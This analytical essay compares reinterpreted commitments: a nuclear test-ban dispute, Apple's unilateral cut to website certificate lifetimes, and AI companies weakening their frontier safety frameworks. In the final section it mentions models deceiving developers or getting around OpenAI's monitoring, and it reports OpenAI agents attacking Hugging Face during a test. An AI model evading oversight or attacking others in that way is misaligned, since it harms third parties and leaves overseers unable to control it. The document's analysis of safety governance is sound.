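Eleven days later, DiNanno's assistant secretary, Christopher Yeaw, said that instruments in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event at 9:18 Greenwich Mean Time and that there was "very little possibility" that it was anything but an explosion, according to Malay Mail's *US accuses China of secret nuclear blasts, to resume own testing* (2026).

China called the accusation "completely groundless" and said that the United States was inventing pretexts to resume its own tests. Other evidence is inconclusive:

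- The treaty's monitoring network, which already operates, recorded "two very small seismic events, twelve seconds apart". Robert Floyd, who heads the organisation that runs it, said these data alone could not establish their cause.
- NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, found a signal that could fit an explosion but said that earthquakes can produce similar patterns. It could neither confirm nor refute the charge.
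- Researchers at CSIS saw no unusual activity in satellite images of Lop Nur, the Chinese test site. They accepted that a test might have happened somewhere the images did not cover, according to IBTimes UK's *Washington Declassifies Evidence of Chinese Underground Nuclear Blast*.

The American government may have better evidence that it has not published. PISM (2026), a Polish research institute, sees some support for the charge in the fact that members of Congress with access to the intelligence have not disputed it. That support is modest at best, since no other government had confirmed the charge when PISM wrote, less than two weeks after DiNanno's speech.

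### What the sensors can detect

Floyd said the network can detect explosions of about 500 tons or more, and that both events in June 2020 were far below that level. His organisation had first said that it detected nothing consistent with a nuclear weapon test. China's ambassador in Vienna cited Floyd in his denial, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China's Permanent Representative to the UN and Other International Organizations in Vienna* (2026). But because the network is reliable only above about 500 tons, it cannot rule out that a country conducted a smaller test.

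Seismologists can detect smaller explosions near a known test site because they can compare a new signal with records of past explosions there. Two specialists at an American weapons laboratory estimated in 2020 that this might reveal underground blasts equivalent to a few tons of TNT or less. A state that wanted to test secretly at Lop Nur would therefore have reason to hide even a small explosion.

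DiNanno said China had done this by "decoupling", or setting off the device in a large underground cavity so that less of the shock reaches the surrounding rock. The largest recorded reduction in apparent yield is a factor of 70, in a salt dome. For hard rock of the kind found at Lop Nur, a 2012 report from the US National Academies estimated a factor of 20 to 40, which would make a 300-ton test look like one of 7.5 to 15 tons. The report also said that a tester could not be sure in advance how well the cavity would work.

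In September 2026 the United States set off a chemical explosion underground in Nevada to improve its ability to detect low-yield nuclear tests, according to NNSA (2026), the agency that maintains American warheads. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) connects the experiment to the charge against China. Better data on decoupling may help identify the next suspicious signal but are unlikely to settle what happened in 2020.

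### How a suspicion becomes a reason to test

A government could conduct a small test because it privately believes the treaty allows it, or because it expects not to be caught. Only the first case is a reinterpretation. DiNanno's account puts China in the second, since he said its military hid the explosions "because it recognized these tests violate test ban commitments". If he is right, China reads the treaty as the United States does and broke it anyway. It is more plausible that Russia privately believes the treaty allows small tests, given what its ambassador said in 1996.

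A secret interpretation of the treaty has almost no legal force, because other governments cannot accept by silence an interpretation they do not know about. It can still influence their actions if they suspect it exists.

Russia ratified the CTBT in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in November 2023 to match the United States, which has signed the treaty but never ratified it. Russia promised not to test unless the United States did.

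Trump's announcement of 30 October 2025 went further, but it was unclear how far. He ordered the Department of War to begin testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025) pointed out in the arms control podcast *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that this department does not test warheads. The Department of Energy does, using many methods that involve no nuclear explosion. Some people thought Trump meant missile tests, and later remarks by his vice president and defence secretary did not clarify what he meant.

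In February 2026 Yeaw said that an equal basis in the order "presumes a response to a prior standard", and he pointed to China or Russia for that standard. He ruled out huge explosions in the atmosphere, but said the United States would not "remain at an intolerable disadvantage". He gave no date and left the decision to Trump.

Yeaw argued that the United States should not keep to a limit that its rivals ignore, not that the CTBT permits small tests. Many people would find this argument fair, but it lets a government loosen its own commitment without defending a looser reading of the treaty. Reagan's lawyers had to publish their interpretation of the ABM Treaty, and senators could compare it with the text. A claim about secret tests is harder to check because it rests largely on intelligence that outsiders cannot examine, and the accused state cannot easily prove that it did not test.

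Matching a test of unknown size is also hard. If the signal of June 2020 came from a nuclear explosion in rock, decoupling could have hidden a true yield up to 40 times the apparent one. An American planner who wanted to be sure of not falling behind would choose the higher figure. If the real test was smaller, the United States would have exceeded the standard it claimed to match, and China could then claim a right to match the United States.

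The size of a test also affects how much an honest state loses by not testing. According to the National Academies report, a test just above the critical point is useful mainly for safety checks and some simple weapon designs, while tests of 100 to 1,000 tons could help a country develop better designs. Yeaw's claim of an "intolerable disadvantage" is therefore more plausible if China has carried out tests in the hundreds of tons, but DiNanno accused it only of preparing for tests of that size.

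A return to full tests would probably help America's rivals most. The Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (2015) lists 1,030 nuclear tests by the United States and 45 by China. China therefore has much more to learn from new tests. Experts quoted in Losey's *Experts* (2025) expected that if the United States resumed full tests, other countries would follow and use the chance to catch up.

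The United States is not known to have conducted a nuclear explosion since Trump's order. In November 2026 Mikhail Ulyanov, Russia's envoy to the International Atomic Energy Agency, still described an American test as a possibility. According to *Tensiuni nucleare la nivel global* (Comănescu, 2026), he said Russia would have to respond to one with "appropriate and proportionate" measures, and that it would be too optimistic to rule out a return to testing.

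### Ways to settle the matter

The CTBT provides for on-site inspections, which could investigate explosions too small for the sensors to identify. These can begin only when the treaty enters into force, and Floyd used the Chinese case to argue that it should. Yeaw drew the opposite conclusion, saying that a treaty whose monitors miss useful tests becomes "basically a fig leaf". Bringing the treaty into force would work better than the present arrangement, but it requires ratification by the states that are accusing each other and by India, Pakistan and North Korea, which have not signed.

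Visits arranged by agreement could start sooner. Scripps News' *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* reported in October 2026 that American and Chinese officials had talked informally about visiting each other's nuclear laboratories. China had raised the idea first, according to one source, and the United States was open to discussing test sites too. It is encouraging that the accused country suggested the visits, though the talks were still preliminary.

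There is a precedent from the Cold War. A 1974 treaty limited American and Soviet underground tests to the equivalent of 150,000 tons of TNT, but the US Senate did not approve it for years, partly because of arguments over whether the Soviet Union was cheating. In August 1988 a Soviet team came to the Nevada Test Site for a Joint Verification Experiment, in which the two countries tried out ways to measure each other's explosions. *Joint Verification Experiment* (Steiger, 2019) quotes the team's leader, Viktor Mikhailov, who thought the main result was the chance to talk to American physicists.

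The present problem is harder than the one in 1988, when scientists had to measure a very large explosion. Inspectors today would need to tell a tiny nuclear yield from none at all. Touring an empty tunnel would show them little, so they would probably have to be there during an experiment, with radiation detectors close enough to register a supercritical reaction. Both governments would worry about exposing weapon designs.

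The five nuclear powers could also jointly declare that any supercritical reaction counts as an explosion. This would remove any doubt left by Russia's wording in 1996 without requiring them to reveal any secrets, though it would not help detect cheating.

None of this has reached formal negotiations. In February Yeaw said that future talks on strategic stability might cover testing and "some means of verification", according to Sputnik's *US to Return to Nuclear Tests on Equal Basis, Without Atmospheric Explosions* (2026). When Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but gave no timetable, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) notes that the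 United States, China and Russia have held a formal dialogue on nuclear matters with Britain and France since 2010, without tangible results on arms control.

### The five questions

1. What did the text say? It banned any nuclear explosion without defining one. By May 1996 all five nuclear powers had said that the ban would have no threshold.
2. Who changed its meaning, and in which direction? Nobody has admitted to doing so. The United States accuses Russia and China of conducting tests that a zero-yield ban prohibits, and says that it may loosen its own restraint to match them.
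3. How did the others respond? Russia and China denied the charges. Russia also withdrew its ratification and promised to answer any American test.
4. What could each side withhold? Each can withhold access to its test sites, which outsiders would need to check the claims. Each can also end its own restraint, but that would free the others to test as well.
5. Where does it stand now? The treaty is not in force, and no government openly defends small tests as lawful. Trump's order stands, although no American nuclear explosion is known to have followed it.

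## Apple and the lifetime of website certificates

In February 2020, Apple announced that from 1 September its software would refuse new website certificates valid for more than 398 days, although the shared limit was 825 days. It announced this openly to the group that had rejected the same rule five months earlier, whereas no government admits to having changed its reading of the test ban treaty. Other browser makers followed Apple, and in July the group adopted 398 days as its limit.

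### What a certificate does

A website certificate is a small file that shows a browser it has reached the right site and helps the two encrypt what they send each other. Suppose a bank opens a website:

1. The bank asks an issuer, also called a certificate authority, for a certificate.
2. The issuer checks that the bank controls the web address, for example by asking it to put a code in the address's public records.
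3. The issuer signs a file that links the address to the bank's encryption key and carries a start date and an end date.
4. When a customer visits, the browser checks the dates and looks for the issuer on its list of trusted issuers.

If the last check fails, the browser shows a warning instead of the page. Many visitors will leave, and apps that use the same server may stop working. Some Russian organisations had this problem in 2026, after foreign issuers withdrew about 11,000 certificates, mainly because of sanctions. When some of the organisations switched to Russian certificates, their sites stopped opening normally in most foreign browsers, according to CNews' *Chrome и Firefox перестанут открывать еще 11 тысяч российских сайтов. Лишают SSL-сертификатов* (2026).

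Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla each decide which certificate issuers their software trusts, much as a state controls entry to its ports. To reach people on iPhones, a website needs a certificate that Apple accepts, so few public websites would buy one from an issuer that Apple has dropped.

Certificate issuers, called certificate authorities (CAs), and browser makers write shared rules in the CA/Browser Forum, an international voluntary body. A proposal needs two-thirds of the issuers' votes and more than half of the browser makers', not counting abstentions, so either group can block it. The Forum's rules have force because browser makers require issuers to meet them as a minimum.

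Before the Forum set any limit, companies sold certificates that lasted eight to ten years, according to Sophos' *SSL/TLS certificate validity chopped down to one year by Apple’s Safari*. The Forum set a maximum of five years in 2011, then lowered it to three in 2015 and to about two (825 days) in 2018.

### The ballot that failed in 2019

Browser makers wanted to shorten the maximum lifetime further. Their first attempt, the CA/Browser Forum's Ballot 185 in 2017, won only one issuer's vote, that of Let's Encrypt, and the browser makers themselves split two to two. By 2019 they were united, and Ryan Sleevi of Google proposed Ballot SC22, which would have cut the maximum to about 13 months from April 2020. Apple and Let's Encrypt endorsed it.

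Sleevi argued in the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC022v2* (2019) that a certificate is only accurate on the day it is issued. If a bank later sells its web address, it may still hold a working certificate for a site that now belongs to someone else. The rules also let an issuer rely on a check up to 825 days old to issue a certificate valid for another 825, so a mistake could last 1,650 days, or four and a half years. The ballot would cut this to a little over two years.

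An issuer can revoke a bad certificate before it expires, but browsers then need a way to learn that it was revoked. Looking up each certificate slows browsing, reveals to a third party which sites people visit, and sometimes gets no answer, whereas a browser can check an expiry date without any lookup.

All seven browser members that voted were in favour. Among the issuers, 11 voted in favour, 20 voted against and two abstained. To pass, the ballot needed the support of 21 of the 31 issuers that voted for or against.

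Entrust, one of the issuers that voted no, explained its vote in a message to the Forum's mailing list (Bailey, 2019, *Ballot SC22*). Bailey called the security problems "hypothetical" and complained that nobody had provided a full analysis of the benefits. Three issuers had surveyed their customers, and 82 per cent of the 3,850 organisations that replied opposed the change. At DigiCert and Entrust, at least 70 per cent of respondents used no automation to replace certificates. For them, halving the lifetime would double both the work and the number of deadlines they could miss. Bailey proposed a committee of browser makers, issuers and website owners to study the question.

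The browser makers did not dispute that the change was unpopular. In *Ballot SC22* (2019), from the same email discussion, Tobias Josefowitz of Opera expected the change to be "vastly unpopular" with website operators but did not think surveys should decide the matter. Sleevi (2019), also in *Ballot SC22*, took DigiCert's results as evidence of "how dysfunctional many enterprise customers remain" in managing certificates.

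The surveys are good evidence of what customers wanted but weaker evidence of harm, because they recorded opinions rather than outages and 71 per cent of the replies came from customers of one company, GoDaddy. But Bailey was right that website owners would bear much of the burden and had no vote in the Forum.

### Apple sets its own limit

The rule Apple set out in a March 2020 notice covered new certificates from issuers on its built-in list, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *TLS Certificates Now Have 398 Day Lifespans*. An 825-day certificate issued on 31 August 2020 would therefore work until December 2022.

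Security Boulevard's *Apple Goes Rogue, Drops Unilateral TLS Certificate Guillotine* (2020) complained about the cut in certificate lifetimes that "Nobody agreed to it". DigiCert's Coclin (2020) pointed out in *One Year Public Trust SSL Certificates* that the Forum had voted the cut down and that Apple had gone ahead "unilaterally".

Apple had a fairly strong formal position. The Forum set 825 days as a maximum, so a 398-day certificate complied with both the Forum's rule and Apple's, and no Forum rule obliged Apple to trust every certificate that met the minimum standard. Apple did not claim that the shared text already required 398 days. But the two-thirds rule was supposed to let issuers block changes they opposed, and Apple's decision left that veto with almost no effect on certificate lifetimes.

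Few websites are willing to turn away Apple's customers, so the strictest large browser effectively sets the limit for everyone, even though issuers could in theory have gone on selling two-year certificates for use with other browsers. Entrust's *Apple Announces 398-Day Maximum Certificate Lifetime* (2020) also warned that Apple might stop trusting the issuer itself. In May, Santoni (2020), an issuer's representative, wrote in *Upcoming limits on trusted certificates* that he understood Apple would treat longer certificates as a violation of its policy, and asked the company to say so publicly. If he was right, an issuer could endanger its whole business by selling a two-year certificate, even to a customer with no Apple users.

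Ducklin's *Google joins Apple in limiting web certificates to one year* reports that Google then added the same limit to Chrome, which would treat longer certificates as "misissued". The consultant Mark Cooper said, without giving a source, that Apple's and Google's browsers together accounted for over 80 per cent of browser use. Mozilla adopted the limit as well. Entrust planned to stop offering two-year certificates on 1 July, according to its *Apple Reduces Validity Period for TLS/SSL Certificates to 398 days*, before the Forum had voted again.

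That vote, on Ballot SC31, ended on 16 July 2020. Sleevi proposed the ballot, which put several of the browser makers' own stricter rules, including the 398-day limit, into the shared text. He argued in the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC031* (2020) that auditors did not necessarily check the separate rules and that issuers found them confusing. The issuers now voted 15 to 4 in favour, with one abstention. On the browser side, five members voted yes and Cisco abstained.

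Of the 20 issuers that had voted no in 2019, seven now voted yes, four voted no again, one abstained and eight did not vote. The Greek issuer HARICA, which had abstained in 2019, voted yes with a caveat. Zacharopoulos (2020), in *VOTING BEGINS*, called the 398-day limit "controversial" and wrote that HARICA's vote did not change the Forum's agreed scope or its commitment to consensus.

### The schedule to 47 days

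Apple proposed the next cut in October 2024. Chrome's team had already suggested 90 days, and the industry expected either Google or Apple to take the matter up, according to a DigiCert webinar. Apple first proposed a final limit of 45 days and soon changed it to 47, according to Sectigo's *Root Causes 442* (2024). It also gave issuers an extra year before the last step.

The Forum approved the plan in April 2025. No issuer voted against it, though Entrust and four others abstained, according to the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025). The maximum lifetime falls in three steps:

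- 200 days from 15 March 2026
- 100 days from 15 March 2027
- 47 days from 15 March 2029

By 2029, issuers will also have to recheck who controls a web address if their last check is more than 10 days old.

| Ballot | Issuers: yes, no, abstain | Browser side: yes, no | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 185 (2017) | 1, 24, 3 | 2, 2 | Failed |
| SC22 (2019) | 11, 20, 2 | 7, 0 | Failed |
| SC31 (2020) | 15, 4, 1 | 5, 0 | Passed |
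| SC-081v3 (2025) | 25, 0, 5 | 4, 0 | Passed |

The first step seems to have gone smoothly for issuers. SSL.com switched to 198-day certificates four days early (update to *398-Day Browser Limit for SSL/TLS Certificates Begins September 1, 2020*). Five weeks after the deadline, the Forum's working group on these certificates reported "Nothing out of the ordinary" (Coclin, 2026, *Final Minutes for CA/B Forum Plenary Meeting*).

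The change did not test website owners until the first 200-day certificates expired. In TechRadar's *Why October 1, 2026, could be the day*, a Sectigo executive predicted "major internet instability" around 1 October. No such wave of outages is known to have followed, but it is too early to say the change caused no problems, because anyone who renewed just before the 200-day limit took effect could still have a certificate that lasts until April 2027.

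Let's Encrypt is shortening certificate lifetimes faster than the Forum requires. It will cut its default lifetime to 64 days on 10 February 2027 (Let's Encrypt, *64-Day Certificate Lifetimes Coming Feb 2027*, 2026) and plans to reach 45 days in 2028 (Markovic, *Let's Encrypt TLS certificate lifetimes to drop from 90 to 64 days*, 2026).

### Whether shorter lifetimes are worth the trouble

The amount of extra work depends mostly on whether renewal is automated. An organisation with 500 certificates makes 500 replacements a year if it renews them annually, and 6,000 if it renews them monthly, as a 47-day limit encourages. If each replacement takes half an hour by hand, the work grows from 250 hours a year to 3,000, which is more than one full-time job. If software renews the certificates, the extra work is small.

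Missed renewals were common even under the old limit. A survey by the security company CyberArk found that 72 per cent of organisations had at least one certificate-related outage in the previous year, according to TechTarget's *TLS certificate lifetime changes*. Shorter lifetimes could lead to more missed renewals by adding deadlines, but they could also reduce them because, as Sleevi argued in 2019, people forget a task they do every two years more easily than a routine one.

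Two incidents in autumn 2026 show how far shorter certificate lifetimes can help against attackers. In September, attackers took over the registries that manage web addresses for three countries or territories and obtained at least 12 certificates for Google and YouTube addresses. Issuers had revoked all of them by 1 October, nine days after the first appeared, according to Akamai's *When DNS Trust Breaks*. Chrome also blocked them directly, but other software depended on the issuers' revocations. A 47-day limit would have done little in those nine days, but it would have helped people whose software never received the revocations, because the certificates would have expired sooner.

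In October, someone obtained secret keys belonging to the issuer eMudhra and could have used them to create false certificates for any site. Firefox and Chrome blocked the affected certificates the same day, according to Root.cz's *Certifikační autoritě eMudhra unikly klíče, prohlížeče urychleně revokují*. Browser makers can therefore act quickly in an emergency, which weakens the claim that only expiry works. But blocking one issuer's eight compromised certificates is much easier than tracking millions of ordinary ones.

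The best argument for short lifetimes may be that they force owners to automate. The Forum's rules already require issuers to revoke certificates within 24 hours in some circumstances, and many owners cannot replace theirs that fast. *403 643 сертификата — в мусор* (Antipov, 2026) reports that in October 2026 GoDaddy revoked 403,643 certificates because of an error in its documentation, and browsers warned visitors away from sites that had not been compromised. Owners with automatic renewal are much more likely to replace revoked certificates in time. But neither the 2019 ballot nor the 2025 one included an estimate of how many attacks a shorter limit would prevent, so Bailey's complaint about the missing analysis is still partly justified.

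### Whether the issuers' consent was free

In 2020 issuers could vote freely, and four of them voted no without any known penalty. But a no vote could not bring back two-year certificates, because Apple and Google would have rejected them anyway. Entrust voted no and still complied with the shorter limit. The seven issuers that changed sides may have been persuaded, but they more likely preferred one written rule to several separate ones once the outcome was settled, so their votes are weak evidence that they thought Apple was right.

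The issuers might have done better by refusing Apple's limit together. If most of them had kept selling two-year certificates, Apple's customers would have seen warnings across much of the web and might have blamed Apple. But each issuer could win business from the others by complying, and 11 had supported the shorter limit from the start.

The issuers' consent in 2025 was more genuine. They got an extra year, and some had a commercial reason to agree, because they sell the automation that shorter lifetimes make necessary. Sectigo's *CA/Browser Forum passes ballot to reduce SSL/TLS certificates* promotes the company's own products alongside the news. Pressure from the Forum also does not easily explain Let's Encrypt's decision to go further than the schedule.

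However, the issuers negotiated knowing what had happened the last time they refused. Tim Callan of Sectigo, who welcomed the result, said in the company's *Root Causes 486* (2025) that "a lot of us were concerned" about going through a similar process again. Apple did not need to threaten anyone, because if the vote had failed, it might have imposed a timetable without the extra year. The issuers seem to have had a real say in how quickly lifetimes would fall, but much less say in whether they would fall at all.

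Browser makers need the power to reject certificates, as the eMudhra case shows, and they have a better claim than issuers to speak for web users. But they can use the same power to settle any disagreement with issuers. At a Forum meeting in March 2026, an issuer's representative asked browser makers to coordinate their separate rules. Apple's representative replied that they tried to, but each programme kept its own goals and policies, according to the CA/Browser Forum's *2026-03-11 Minutes of the Forum F2F Meeting 67* (2026). Google had just consulted issuers on a new Chrome policy and answered about 80 questions, then given them 22 days to acknowledge the final text.

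Google is also drafting its own policy for certificates designed to withstand quantum computers. Ristić expects these certificates to last only a week (*Get Ready for Seven-Day Certificates*, 2026).

### The five questions

1. What did the text say? The Forum's rules allowed certificates to last up to 825 days, and its members had just rejected a shorter limit. The rules did not stop a browser maker from demanding more.
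2. Who changed its meaning, and in which direction? Apple tightened the standard for every issuer by changing what its own software would accept. It left the shared text alone until the Forum amended it.
3. How did the others respond? Issuers complained and complied. Google and Mozilla adopted the same limit, and the Forum wrote it into the rules about five months after Apple's announcement.
4. What could each side withhold? Apple could withhold access to its users and, in the extreme, its trust in an issuer. Issuers could withhold their votes, but they could not keep a refusal going while their rivals sold certificates that Apple accepted.
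5. Where does it stand now? The limit is 200 days and will fall to 47 by March 2029 under a schedule that no issuer voted against. Browser makers can still set stricter rules of their own.

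## How AI companies rewrote their frontier safety commitments

Apple could shorten the lifetime of everyone's certificates because websites needed its users, but no AI company has that kind of leverage over the others. Each has promised its rivals, governments and the public that it will limit its own conduct. In 2025 and 2026, three of them weakened their promises or interpreted them more loosely than their critics did.

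### What the companies promised

Governments began collecting such promises in 2023. That July, seven American companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. They agreed, among other things, to test their models before release, protect them from theft and publish reports on significant new ones. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple followed in 2024.

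The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, asked for more. The full text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), part of a database of AI policy documents, lists 16 signatories from the United States, Canada, France, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and China. More had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company promised to:

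- publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025
- set thresholds at which the severe risks from a model would be "intolerable" unless it reduced them
- explain how it would keep risks below those thresholds
- in the extreme, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not do so

Suppose a company sets its threshold at the ability to help someone with a basic science degree make a known biological weapon. If tests show that a new model can do this, the company has to add safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous questions. If no safeguard works well enough, the company has promised not to release the model.

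Each signatory writes its own thresholds, judges whether a model has crossed them, and amends the document containing them when it wants to. At OpenAI, a group of company leaders recommends safeguards, and senior management accepts or rejects their advice, with oversight from a board committee. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer, whose duties include "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application".

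The shared text also lets the companies' "approaches (as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII)" evolve as the science does, provided that they publish their reasons. The promise not to develop or deploy is in paragraph IV, so on a literal reading it may evolve too, and only broad outcomes such as managing risks effectively are fixed. The clause was probably meant to let companies improve their methods, since it refers to the state of the science, and paragraph IV does use the word "commit". Even so, the wording gives a company a respectable defence if it explains itself in public.

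Most signatories published a framework. In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, Peter Wildeford, a forecaster who writes about AI policy, describes how Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and others released or updated theirs around the Paris summit in February 2025. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, later compared twelve frameworks, ten of them from the original 16 signatories. The other six signatories, IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute of Abu Dhabi, were not on METR's list, though it may not have been complete.

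The disputes since then have involved companies that did publish frameworks or reports. Two companies amended their documents, and in two other cases a company kept the wording but disagreed with its critics about what it required.

| Change | Stricter position | Looser position | How it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, March 2025 | Publish a safety report with a significant public release | An "experimental" release can come first | Reading |
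| OpenAI, April 2025 | Safeguards do not depend on what rivals do | OpenAI may reduce them if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones | Amendment |
| OpenAI, February 2026 | High cyber capability requires safeguards against a misaligned model | Only if the model can also act alone for long periods | Reading |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | No training or deployment without adequate safeguards | Delay only under certain competitive conditions | Amendment |

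### Google's "experimental" release

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the document describing a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. Within days, anyone could use the model for free. Google published a short model card about three weeks after the release and added more detail later.

Google said that the model was an experimental version, released to get feedback, and that it had already tested the model for safety. It said it would publish a model card when the product became generally available. Waiting makes some sense, because a company may change an experimental model several times, and a report on the first version could soon become misleading.

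In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, that accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. They wanted Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it. Google replied that it was meeting its commitments and that outside testers, including the British government's AI Security Institute, had examined its models.

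Google had a fair point about timing, because the Seoul signatories agreed to assess risks before deployment and to report publicly on their models' capabilities and limitations, but set no deadline for the reports. Google's critics had the better argument about what counts as a release. The 2023 commitment covered significant "public releases" with no exception for experiments, and people can misuse a model even if it is labelled experimental. If that label can postpone a report, a company could keep using it for as long as the report would be inconvenient.

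### OpenAI's clause about its rivals

OpenAI's first framework, published in December 2023, let the company deploy a model only if it rated the remaining risk "medium" or lower after safeguards. On 15 April 2025 it issued a second version. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model with "High" capability in biology or cybersecurity still needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before release. But another developer might release such a model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI could then lower its own requirements in that area, on these conditions:

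1. It has rigorously confirmed what the rival did.
2. It judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk.
3. It announces the change publicly.
4. It stays more protective than the rival and shares information to prove it.

One company's safeguards achieve less once a rival has none. If anyone can get instructions for a weapon from an unprotected model, another company prevents little harm by refusing to give them. It still pays for its filters, which also block some biologists doing legitimate work.

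Critics quickly attacked the clause, according to Fortune (2025). They included Max Tegmark, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks. The clause could lead to a race to the bottom, which OpenAI's last condition is meant to prevent but only partly does. Suppose safeguards could be scored out of ten, OpenAI and another careful company both score 9, and a reckless one releases a model at 4. Both careful companies could drop to 5 and still be more protective than the reckless one. If it then fell to 2, they could fall to 3. They would have to stay above the weakest developer, but its safeguards would determine how far they could lower their own.

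The second condition should stop this, because a fall from 9 to 5 might well increase the overall risk. But OpenAI would make that judgement itself, while losing customers to the reckless company. The clause is still better than silently lowering the safeguards, since outsiders would at least know that OpenAI had used it. OpenAI is not known to have done so.

In the same revision, OpenAI also narrowed the framework by removing persuasion, such as political disinformation, from the risks it covers. OpenAI reasoned that persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm, which is the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It said it would deal with persuasion through its usage rules instead.

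### OpenAI reads its own table

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. In its safety report, OpenAI treated the model as its first with High capability in cybersecurity. It did this as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold.

For such a model, the framework's table of safeguards includes one against misalignment, in which a model works against its developers' intentions, for example by deceiving them or hiding what it can do. OpenAI must have this safeguard in place for "large-scale internal deployment", when many copies of the model work inside the company. According to Fortune (2026), the Midas Project, an American watchdog group, said OpenAI had apparently released the model without this safeguard. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and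 said the new safety report had clarified it.

The dispute depends on two columns of the table. The column of safeguards requires protection against misalignment for High cyber capability and adds no further condition. The column of risks describes two dangers:

- The model could help criminals to automate cyberattacks.
- "In conjunction with" long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction, the model could get around OpenAI's own monitoring.

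OpenAI argued that the misalignment safeguards address only the second danger, so a model needs them only if it has both abilities. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown long-range autonomy.

This makes sense as policy, because a model that cannot act alone for long has little chance to escape control. In the framework, OpenAI also calls its list of safeguards "guidelines" and tells staff to choose them by working out how harm could occur in each deployment. But the table uses the word "require", and a reader would normally expect any condition on a requirement to appear next to it. OpenAI also made an important safeguard depend on long-range autonomy, which the framework lists among capabilities that may need more research before anyone can measure them rigorously.

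The Midas Project's reading fits the wording better, though OpenAI's explanation of what it meant is plausible. A company in that position would normally correct the document before relying on the correction, but OpenAI published its clarification with the model that needed it. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* lists the case under "Evading the rules" and notes that, in the same report, OpenAI claimed to be activating the safeguards that came with a High rating.

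In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test, some experts again asked whether OpenAI had properly implemented the safeguards against misalignment for internal use, according to Fortune (2026). The incident involved later models, so it does not prove that the February reading was wrong, but it does show that the risk at issue was more than theoretical.

### Anthropic gives up its promise to pause

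Anthropic published the first of these frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Version 2.2 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still called it a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless" safeguards kept the risks at acceptable levels. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research institute GovAI, explains that in practice this was a promise to pause if the company's models improved faster than its safeguards.

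Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 24 February 2026. It divides the old commitments into recommendations for the whole industry and plans that Anthropic will carry out whatever its rivals do. The strictest safeguards are now recommendations, and Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

In an appendix, Anthropic still makes a limited promise to delay "highly capable" models, those that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. It will delay such a model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, or strong evidence that every competitor at that level has strong safety measures that Anthropic has yet to match. If Anthropic is well ahead, it might stop work because it cannot show that a model is safe. But if a careless rival catches up three months later, Anthropic no longer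 has to wait, even if it has made no progress on safety.

Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons for the change:

- Tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests did not prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial also left the answer unclear.
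- Governments had moved slowly, and the political climate in the United States had turned against regulation.
- The strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company. A report from RAND described security against the most capable states as "currently not possible".

All three rest on an argument about competition. Anthropic argues that if one developer pauses while others continue, those with the weakest protections will set the pace and the careful one will lose its influence. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said that it made no "sense for us to make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in Sofi, 2026, *The World Has Arms Control Regimes, But AI Companies Are Not Answering*).

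The argument is reasonable, but rivals were already competing with Anthropic when it made the promise in 2023. One commenter in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, objected that the company could have made its promise conditional on what others did from the start, but had presented it as unconditional. This slightly overstates the case, because a footnote in the earlier policy allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival was about to cross a threshold without equivalent ones. But a reader of the main text would have thought the promise was much firmer than the footnote made it.

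Anthropic also concedes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". Like Reagan's government in 1985, it claimed a freedom it did not yet need. That was more honest than waiting until a pause would have blocked a release. The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thought the company was "basically giving up on hard commitments", but he gave it credit for saying so openly and early.

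In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against theft by sophisticated insiders. That same month, it applied ASL-3 safeguards to a model for the first time. The company argued that someone trying to build a weapon was more likely to trick a public model into helping than to recruit one of the few employees who could steal it. That may be right, but relaxing a standard just as it falls due gives people reason to doubt the company's motive.

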